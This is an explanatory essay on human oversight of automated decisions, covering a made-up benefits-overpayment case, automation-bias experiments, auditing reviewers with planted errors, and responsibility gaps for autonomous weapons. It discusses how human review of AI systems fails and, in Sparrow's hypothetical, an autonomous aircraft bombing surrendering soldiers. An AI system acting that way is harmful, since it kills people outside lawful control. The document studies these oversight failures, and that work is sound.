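In an invented example, Marta receives €800 a month in benefits. In March a program adds up six deposits from her brother and calculates an overpayment of €3,000. She owes nothing, because she passed the money on for someone else's care and the agency's rules don't count such money as income. To recover the €3,000, the agency withholds €200 a month from her benefits starting in April, and an appeal takes three months.

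**The person decides before seeing the output.** A caseworker receives Marta's file without the program's result, writes to her, reads the care home's receipts and records that she owes nothing. The caseworker sees the program's figure of €3,000 only after recording this decision. If the two disagree, a second caseworker examines the file. This protects the caseworker's independent judgement and lets the agency compare its staff fairly with its software.

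The main drawback is the time required. If a full investigation takes an hour and checking an output takes five minutes, 1,000 cases need 1,000 hours instead of 83. Also, if caseworkers receive only the files that the program has flagged, they know the output as soon as a file arrives. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in other files, which means more work and intrusive questions for families it has no reason to suspect.

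**The person confirms the output.** The caseworker sees "undeclared income: €3,000" and chooses whether to accept it. A careful caseworker might notice that €500 leaves the account a day after each deposit and phone Marta, but a hurried one accepts the figure, and Marta first hears about it when the agency tells her she is in debt. This design is cheap and can catch obvious mistakes, but how much it protects her depends on the caseworker's time and habits. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can create a false sense of security. An agency could reduce the danger by forbidding caseworkers to confirm a debt until they have heard from the claimant.

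**Only a person may decide against a claimant.** The program may close a case in the claimant's favour, but it cannot establish a debt. It clears most families at once and sends Marta's file to a caseworker, who must hear her and give reasons before deciding against her. Her payments continue until the caseworker decides. Wrong approvals cost public money, and dishonest claimants may learn what the program lets through, so the agency needs to check a random sample of the cases the program clears.

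Caseworkers will know that the program did not clear the files they receive, and may treat those files as recruiters treat red applicants. Delay can also do harm. Marta can wait because her benefits continue, but a new applicant has no income until somebody approves the claim. The agency would need to set a deadline for human decisions on new applications or make temporary payments after a certain time. In Britain, the safeguards for automated decisions would also cover the program's approvals, because the ICO counts granting a benefit as a legal effect.

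**The machine decides, with human review on appeal.** The program establishes the debt, sends the notice and starts the deductions. This is the fastest and cheapest arrangement, and it treats identical records identically. But Marta has to discover the mistake, understand the notice and persuade a reviewer. If 150 of every 1,000 notices are wrong and 30% of those families appeal, 105 families will pay money they do not owe without a person having reviewed their cases. Suspending deductions during an appeal would protect Marta if she appeals, but not the 105 families who don't.

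| | When the agency hears Marta | Who can reverse the decision | What Marta loses, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person decides first** | Before any decision | A second caseworker, then an appeal reviewer | Nothing, apart from some weeks of worry |
| **Person confirms** | Beforehand if the caseworker asks, otherwise on appeal | The caseworker before confirming, then an appeal reviewer | Nothing if the caseworker asks, otherwise the same as when the machine decides |
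| **Machine may only grant** | Before a caseworker finds a debt | The caseworker, then an appeal reviewer | Nothing, apart from the wait |
| **Machine decides** | Only on appeal | An appeal reviewer | €600 until the appeal succeeds after three months, or €3,000 over 15 months if she never appeals |

Reversing the decision has to include correcting the record. If the reviewer cancels the debt but nobody records what the deposits are for, the program will flag the next one, and any other agency that received the result may still treat Marta as a suspect.

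For overpayments of this size, letting the machine grant but not refuse seems the best of the four options, provided that payments continue and the caseworker hears the claimant first. Having caseworkers decide before they see the output is probably too expensive for every case, but it is worth doing on a random sample to check whether they are following the program in the rest. Involving a person only on appeal is easier to defend for a debt of €20, if the agency collects nothing while the appeal is open.

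Decisions about liberty leave less room for this kind of saving, because nobody can give back time spent in jail. A judge should hear the defendant before ordering detention, and could write down a provisional decision before looking at any risk score. Software might still release some low-risk defendants without a hearing. British law already treats favourable and unfavourable decisions differently in policing. *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now defines a significant decision by its adverse effects. The judge would know that the software had not released the remaining defendants, and so would need to hear the prosecution's evidence and not just the score. Police have to check a face match before making an arrest, while an officer can still ask the person where they were at the time and verify the answer.

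## Designing and testing human review

Having a person confirm a face match or a suspected debt protects nobody unless the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the reviewer acts on bad advice, for example by confirming Marta's debt because the program counted her brother's deposits as income. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the reviewer does nothing because the program raised no alarm. People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

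### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

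People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These figures measure how often people switched, not how often switching was a mistake. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, barely better than guessing. Many of them therefore had good reason to take advice.

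*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see from the picture that the AI's advice was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Across the experiment, cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether human or AI, had been thoroughly tested, while the public hardly reacted to that information.

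This suggests that military education helps, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and more of them studied science or engineering. They had volunteered in return for bonus points on a course. The public had done the task three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also not serving officers, and they were not tested in combat.

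The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds, but this is hard to interpret because the number of rounds behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The 45% figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change. If so, the rates for following wrong advice are probably too low, because people who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no need to switch.

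People did much worse in a simulated drone war. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight pictures of places, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second per picture. They then showed one picture again without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and never learned whether they had been right.

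In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 online participants reversed 66.7% of these decisions, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. It made no difference in the first experiment whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot that talked and gestured.

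These results probably differ from the cadets' in large part because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a picture. Those who changed their minds had rated their initial confidence at about 50 out of 100, and someone that unsure has a reason to listen to a partner. They still trusted this partner too much, since it had told them that it could make mistakes and they had no evidence that it was reliable. A caseworker who sees only "undeclared income: €3,000" is in much the same position as these participants, while one who also has Marta's bank statements can check the claim, much as the cadets could. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from them how much the ability to check matters by itself.

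Reviewers may also follow a machine selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive-policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Such officers might correct a faulty program, but they might also ignore a sound one that contradicts their prejudices. In similar experiments, people in the Netherlands judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance. Participants did not generally follow an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later version with civil servants did not find this pattern, but it took place shortly after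 a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks, which may have made officials more careful.

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the researchers prepared the advice or chose it at random and labeled it as coming from an AI. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how professionals respond to a current model that can defend its recommendation and answer questions. A fluent explanation could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

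### When people and machines do better together

A reviewer might miss many errors and still improve the final decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

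On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two groups of researchers could have drawn opposite conclusions from two tasks in one of these experiments, which used the same type of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

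| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to overrule.

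These findings complicate the argument that people should check a machine because it is so capable. The more a machine outperforms its reviewers, the more likely they are to make its decisions less accurate. Accuracy is only one purpose of review, though, and these experiments did not measure whether anyone could answer for the decision or had listened to the person affected. They also predate current models, and many used volunteers on artificial tasks.

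A promising alternative is to give people only the part of the work they do better. A program can add up Marta's deposits more reliably than a caseworker, so the caseworker has little reason to repeat the sum and can instead find out what the money was for. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. In those three, the person and the program together did slightly better than either alone, by 0.22, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

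### What review does to 1,000 flags

Suppose a fraud-detection program flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer catches 30% of the wrong flags, so 70 innocent people still face an accusation. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct flags and so misses 45 real overpayments. The review therefore increases the number of errors from 100 to 115.

More generally, let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the number of errors only if

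*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *r*.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed overpayment, though, the review reduces the harm from 1,000 units to 745 and is well worth having. Suppose engineers then improve the program until only 10 of its 1,000 flags are wrong. The same reviewer catches three of these and rejects about 50 correct flags. This prevents 30 units of harm but adds about 50, so the review now does more harm than good by this measure. The agency would need a more careful reviewer, or one who checks only the doubtful cases.

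The calculation leaves out the overpayments that the program never flagged. Someone who reviews only flags cannot find those, however diligent they are.

#### Shared blind spots

When reviewers catch an average of 30% of wrong flags, some wrongly flagged people can have a much better chance of being cleared than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong flags come with a clue in the file, such as a payment to a care home the day after each deposit. The other 40 involve facts that are not in any record, perhaps because the family paid a carer in cash. The reviewer catches half of the first 60 and none of the other 40, for a total of 30. More time with the files might help the reviewer catch the remaining 30 errors that have a clue, but the 40 without one would still get through.

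Adding a second reviewer may achieve less than it appears to. If each reviewer independently caught 30% of 100 errors, the second would catch 21 of the 70 that the first missed, leaving 49. A second reviewer who read the same file in the same way would miss the same 70 and might reject up to 43 more correct flags, in which case the second review would only add errors.

Shared blind spots can also make a reviewer useless without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers teach the program to recognise care-home payments and the other clues. It no longer makes the 60 mistakes that a reviewer could have caught, so the reviewer's catch rate falls from 30% to zero. If managers still assume it is 30%, they will expect 28 of the remaining 40 wrong flags to get through, when in fact all 40 will.

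Checks are most useful when they fail in different ways. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because people and machines made systematically different errors, which partly cancelled out. For the fraud program, this favours having a reviewer phone the family over having one read the same bank records again.

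### Whether requiring review makes things worse

Policymakers often respond to the risks of government algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them, which Green argues can do harm even when the person tries hard. The 41 oversight policies that Green examined create a false sense of security and can help to legitimise faulty software. By promising that a caseworker will check every result, an agency can make the public accept a faulty program that it could not otherwise justify, even though the promise does not improve the program. When the program harms someone, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion article in which Green and a co-author extend the warning to "even 'meaningful' human involvement".

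Green would therefore require agencies to justify the algorithm itself before adopting it and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Defenders of human review can reply that the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice, and that Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI generally did better than people alone. The second result supports giving AI to caseworkers who would otherwise decide unaided, but it is weaker evidence that caseworkers will correct the AI.

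A second reply is that removing the requirement for human review would not stop agencies from using the algorithm. An agency under pressure to save money might keep the program and dismiss the caseworkers, and Marta would then have nobody to tell about her mother's care home. Bad review could instead be a reason to write better rules. For example, the rules could require the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, which are that reviewers have the power, knowledge, self-control and motivation to prevent harm.

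These replies show that human review can be worth having, but they don't answer Green's complaint that agencies rely on it without checking that it works. Requiring evidence would address that complaint, and agencies could still keep the reviewer. Public approval is a separate safeguard that can settle whether people accept a program's aims and error rate, but not what that rate is.

### Changes that may help reviewers

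**Time and workload.** In remarks reported by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green pointed out that reviewers often have little time and many cases. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and also obscured the picture more, so they don't isolate the effect of time. The case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on common sense, since a caseworker with five minutes per file cannot phone a claimant, wait for receipts and read them. Extra time won't help, though, if the reviewer has nothing more to examine.

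**Information.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations from the machine nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference on average. Explanations did not increase the Dutch police officers' trust either. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed research on remedies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A list of Marta's deposits and withdrawals would therefore probably be more useful to the caseworker than a paragraph on why the program flagged her as suspicious.

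Information about the machine's record may also help. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser that had undergone more testing, which is sensible if the testing is described accurately. A screen could show the caseworker that most of the program's mistakes last year involved money for relatives, which would be more specific than a warning that the program can be wrong.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer may help protect their independence, but it doesn't guarantee it. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments decided first, and those in the drone experiments still reversed most of their decisions. Because everyone answered first, the experiments can't show whether people would have done even worse if they had seen the advice first. Deciding first also leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgement, so an auditor can see who changed a correct answer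 after seeing a wrong one.

**Training.** The comparison with West Point is encouraging, but other differences between the groups could explain the result. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI might increase reliance on it if people come away with only a little knowledge. Long experience does not reliably prevent over-reliance. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, one study suggested that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram, but another found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Practice on cases where the machine fails seems more useful than a lecture on how it works, although none of these experiments tested that.

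**Authority.** If a reviewer rejects 30 mistaken flags and a supervisor restores half of them, only 15 errors are corrected. None of the experiments varied the reviewer's authority, so the argument for granting it rests more on logic than on data. Small burdens can weaken authority as much as formal rules can, for example when a caseworker can accept a flag with one click but must write a page to reject it. The agency could ask for an equally short reason either way.

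In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use case studies of driver assistance, airliners and air defence to recommend combining changes to training, design and working procedures. Such case studies can show how a failure happened, but not how many errors each change would have prevented. Of these remedies, giving reviewers independent facts to check has the best support, but the evidence is not strong enough for an agency to assume it will work for its own staff.

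### How to audit the reviewers

Many organisations judge human review by its override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the machine's output. This says little by itself. Three reviewers could each receive the same 1,000 flags, including the 100 wrong ones, and reject 75 of them:

| | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags rejected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful reviewer** | 75 | 0 | 25 |
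| **Reviewer in the earlier example** | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| **Reviewer who picks at random** | About 8 | About 67 | About 160 |

All three have an override rate of 7.5%. A rate close to zero is equally ambiguous, since the machine may be excellent. The rate can still give reason to investigate. For example, if it halves in a month when nobody has changed the software, something has probably changed in the office.

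To learn how many errors reviewers catch, an auditor has to know where the errors are. Waiting for appeals won't reveal this, since many people never appeal. A better method is to plant errors, as follows:

1. Decide beforehand how good the reviewers need to be, and what will happen if they are not.
2. Prepare test files with known answers, including wrong flags and correct ones.
3. Mix them into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers can't tell which files are tests.
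4. Block the test files from having any real effect, such as a letter to a claimant or a stopped payment.
5. Count how many wrong flags the reviewers catch and how many correct ones they reject.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Planted errors need to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find errors. If one file in 100 contains a planted error, a test with 60 planted errors needs a queue of 6,000 files.

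For weapons, planted errors belong in exercises and simulators, because a false target in a live feed could distract an operator from a real one or get somebody killed. In an exercise, testers could show the operator an ambulance that the software has labelled as a rocket truck and see whether the operator calls off the attack.

#### What 18 out of 60 proves

Suppose that the reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted errors, or 30%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

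[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If reviewers catch 18 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 20% and 43%. If 100 of the program's real flags are wrong, between 57 and 80 would probably get past review. To measure a rate near 30% to within about five percentage points, the auditor would need roughly 320 planted errors.

The uncertainty matters most when the agency has set a pass mark. Suppose it allows at most 20 of the 100 wrong flags to get through, so reviewers must catch at least 80%. They would have to catch at least 55 of 60 planted errors for the whole interval to lie above 80%. At 18 of 60, the whole interval lies far below 80%, so the agency doesn't need a bigger test to know that its review is failing.

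The test should also measure how often reviewers reject correct flags, or they could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If they reject 15 of 300 flags known to be correct, their false rejection rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

The interval assumes that the 60 results are independent. If three caseworkers reviewed 20 files each and one was exhausted, the real uncertainty is greater. The interval also assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones, which is harder to ensure because auditors tend to plant errors they can imagine. Realistic errors can come from past appeals or from a random sample of real flags that investigators examine from scratch by talking to the people concerned.

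Auditors should report the results by type of error as well as in total. The 18 catches might be 15 out of 20 arithmetical mistakes, 3 out of 20 cases of mistaken identity, and none of 20 cases like Marta's. By the 3/*n* rule, the true catch rate for cases like Marta's could still be up to about 15%. The average of 30% would hide how little protection people who support a relative have.

#### Time, understanding and authority

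The time spent on each case can show that reviewers are not properly reviewing it. If it takes six minutes to read the documents and the typical reviewer approves a case in 40 seconds, the reviewer has not read them. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Testers can also compare the time reviewers spent on planted errors they caught with the time they spent on those they missed. If the times are similar, lack of information may be a bigger problem than haste.

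Auditors can test whether reviewers understand the machine by asking them what it will do in a new case, and why. A caseworker should be able to say that the program will count a brother's deposits as income even if the money went straight to a care home. A drone operator should know whether the software checks for buses. Asking about specific failures reveals more than asking whether someone has finished a training course.

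The auditor also needs to test whether reviewers have authority in practice. The auditor can follow a flag that a reviewer has rejected to see whether the payment continues, how long the correction takes, and whether a manager reverses it. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, these checks also give a regulator or court better evidence of it than a signature on each file.

If reviewers score poorly, the agency should examine the job before blaming the staff. When no reviewer catches a certain type of error, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness. Until the agency has fixed the problem and repeated the test, it should not count the review as a safeguard when deciding how much autonomy to give the program.

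### Measuring control in a partly automated car

Planted errors can also help test whether a person and machine together meet the conditions for meaningful human control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried this with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car drove at a steady 50 kilometres an hour on a country road and mostly steered itself past slower traffic. In each automated trial, it headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away.

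The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. In one, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel continuously, so the driver could feel the car's steering and correct it. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over. George and colleagues measured reaction times, how close the near misses were, and how strongly the driver and the car pushed against each other. After each trial, drivers rated how much control they felt they had, whether the car understood their intentions, and how responsible they felt. The questions came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from tracking and tracing.

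Drivers reacted faster and kept a greater margin of time before a possible collision when they shared the steering continuously. Constant involvement seems to have kept them ready to act. This result fits the concern that people who only watch a machine lose attention.

George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between the drivers' feelings and their behaviour, but the data confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the car pushed against each other more. Another relationship was significant but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the motorcyclist reported more control. One possible reason is that a late reaction requires a larger movement of the wheel, which may feel more like being in charge.

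The force on the wheel is the closest the experiment came to measuring tracking, since it shows when the car is working against what the driver wants. But the car followed a recorded path and did not understand drivers' intentions, so they could feel understood simply because the path happened to suit them. George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not show that a person is in control. They tested 24 people, mostly from one university, and present the results as a trial of the method, not as general findings about drivers.

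Their method has six steps. Researchers choose a situation in which the person and the machine may have different goals, decide which properties of control matter there, and write questions about how people experience them. They then choose measurements of behaviour, run the experiment, and revise the questions and measurements if necessary. The method could be adapted to other machines. For the drone in the school-bus example, researchers could move the bus into the blast area at different moments and record whether the operator noticed it, gave the order to stop, and did so in time. They could also ask how much control the operator felt, but they should disregard a high rating if the missile hit the bus.

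## Naming who is responsible

Suppose a drone hits a school bus even though engineers tested its software and a trained operator was watching. The children's parents may want an explanation, compensation and someone's punishment, and these demands may fall on different people. People are answerable for a harm if they owe an explanation of their part in it. They are blameworthy only if they did something wrong and have no good excuse, and liable if the law makes them pay or punishes them. Many disputes about responsibility gaps come from confusing these three kinds of responsibility.

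### How a gap could arise

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an owner who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

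A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the lift isn't defective, because it learns by trial and error and will occasionally make mistakes. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, though a manufacturer might still answer for selling them without a proper warning. Armies can avoid part of the problem by using weapons that cannot learn during a mission, since, as Miller (2025) points out, these may be fairly predictable.

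Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identified them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible, and senseless to hold the machine responsible, so using such weapons is unethical. He thinks we owe even our enemies someone who takes responsibility for killing them, and that without this we treat them "like vermin". He accepts that every war includes some accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

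### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. An aircraft that learns may also act on its experience more than on its original program, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The warning doesn't leave a gap in responsibility, because it only moves responsibility to the army. The comparison with parents is weak because programmers, unlike parents, design their product for combat and sell it to an army. Sparrow also makes an exception for negligence, so his argument doesn't excuse programmers who, for example, never tested how the aircraft treats surrendering soldiers.

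Sparrow accepts that an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough for commanders to be held responsible in the same way. He thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence but don't determine what it does. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves.

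Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving weapons to people who are not competent to use them is at least negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and walking away. The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is therefore his claim that the commander is not responsible.

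Sparrow excludes the machine because punishment requires someone who can suffer. For the punishment to make sense, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if we later found it innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses possible reasons to punish robots anyway. But even a meaningful punishment would not explain to the dead soldiers' families why people had sent the aircraft.

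Someone is therefore to blame unless the makers took proper care, the commander had good reason to trust the aircraft, and it did something neither could have foreseen.

### Answering for a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) accepts that responsibility requires control and examines what a commander controls. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it wrongly bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander controlled whether anyone faced the risk of such an attack, but not whether those particular soldiers died, because the drone might have attacked others or nobody.

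Himmelreich compares this to a case in which a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. In a more innocent case, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The team head has to explain the decision but may have done nothing wrong.

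This is a good reply for commanders who knew the risk and could have kept the drone on the ground. But control matters less to responsibility than Himmelreich suggests. He says the commander controls the outcome that the drone bombs some targets or none, but that is true of any flight. Whether the commander knew the risk, or ought to have found out, matters more. If the manufacturer had deceived the commander about the drone's error rate, the commander would have had just as much control over the launch, but also a good excuse.

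Baum and colleagues argue that people whose role includes guarding against a type of harm must answer for it even if they did everything right, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". The person may justify what happened, offer an excuse or apologise, and can be blamed only if no justification or excuse holds. Simpson and Müller likewise hold a drug company responsible for side effects it knows its drug can cause, even when nobody is to blame.

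A commander could also sign a statement before a mission, accepting punishment for whatever the weapon does. Kiener (2022) rejects this way of closing the responsibility gap, but argues that people can choose to become answerable after an AI system has caused harm. This seems right, because a promise can create a duty to explain or compensate but cannot make an innocent person guilty. An army could also use such statements to choose scapegoats in advance.

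### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when such gaps occur and why they would be so bad. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about words and doesn't settle how bad a particular gap is. If a state investigates each wrongful death, compensates the family and repairs the weapon, having nobody to blame is much less troubling than if it does none of these.

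The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that our ways of holding others responsible are varied and flexible enough to adapt, and that some might apply to machines. For instance, we might correct a robot's behaviour without thinking that it deserves to suffer. This approach suits a lift better than a killing by a drone, because retraining the drone would not give the parents anyone to question.

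John Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. Some choices are tragic, such as deciding which of two dying patients gets the only ventilator, and whoever makes them may carry the guilt for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor that burden, but the hospital would still have to answer for the rule the machine follows. Relieving soldiers of guilt is harder to welcome. Rosert and Sauer worry that a society whose soldiers feel no guilt may stop caring about killing.

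Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that responsibility gaps don't exist, because some harms are nobody's fault and designers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly blamed for the rest. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. The remedy for that is to reduce the risk. If a drone hits a school bus, punishing someone leaves the drone as dangerous as before, while a smaller search area or a better way to abort protects the next bus. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it can reasonably ask who made that decision.

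### When many people each contribute a little

Most of these replies are easiest to apply to one commander with one weapon. In the earlier invented example, a drone mission with tight limits had about a 5% chance of a wrongful attack. It involved ten encounters with civilian vehicles, each with a 0.5% chance of a false match. Suppose an engineer now releases an update that doubles the false-match rate, a planner doubles the search area, and a commander doubles the flight time. Any one of these changes would have raised the chance of a wrongful attack to just under 10%. Together they raise it to

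1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

All three people can truthfully say that their own change was modest.

Himmelreich's reply is less useful here. He assumes an idealised army in which people at each level control separate things, but these three control the same risk. His definition of control also requires that the outcome would not happen without the person's order. If two officers would each have launched the drone had the other refused, neither could have prevented the flight by refusing alone, so neither clearly had control in his sense. His reply still applies to an officer who knows about the 33%, launches the drone and could have prevented the flight.

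Miller's account of joint responsibility works well for a crew. In his example, a soldier reports that a man is burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They share an aim and rely on one another, so each is morally responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the others for the death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for responsibility throughout the chain of command. The engineer who wrote the update is harder to include, because they may know nothing about this strike. But Miller gives designers a share of the responsibility if they knew that the weapon could behave unpredictably.

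Baum and colleagues add that responsibility "is not a pie", meaning that holding one more person responsible doesn't leave less for the others. In their scheme, the user answers for poor instructions or careless checks, and the provider answers if the system fails to follow good instructions. They leave aside cases with several people in charge, but the same principle seems to hold there. The engineer's responsibility for the update doesn't reduce the planner's responsibility for the search area.

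This still doesn't identify who should have noticed the 33%. The idea of a control gap helps because it lets us say the combined risk is too high without dividing it among the contributors. To keep the total from getting too high, someone must have the job of checking it. Miller argues that institutions can close gaps by designing roles that give people new responsibilities. Of these replies, designing roles is the most useful when many people contribute, but it works only if the institution does it before the harm occurs.

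### The operator who takes the blame

The wrong person can also get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator is an easy target because they were present, had a button and were formally in charge. Investigators can also see what the operator failed to do much more easily than a design decision from years earlier.

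Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical danger to be that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. After a single strike, the commander may blame the software while investigators blame the operator.

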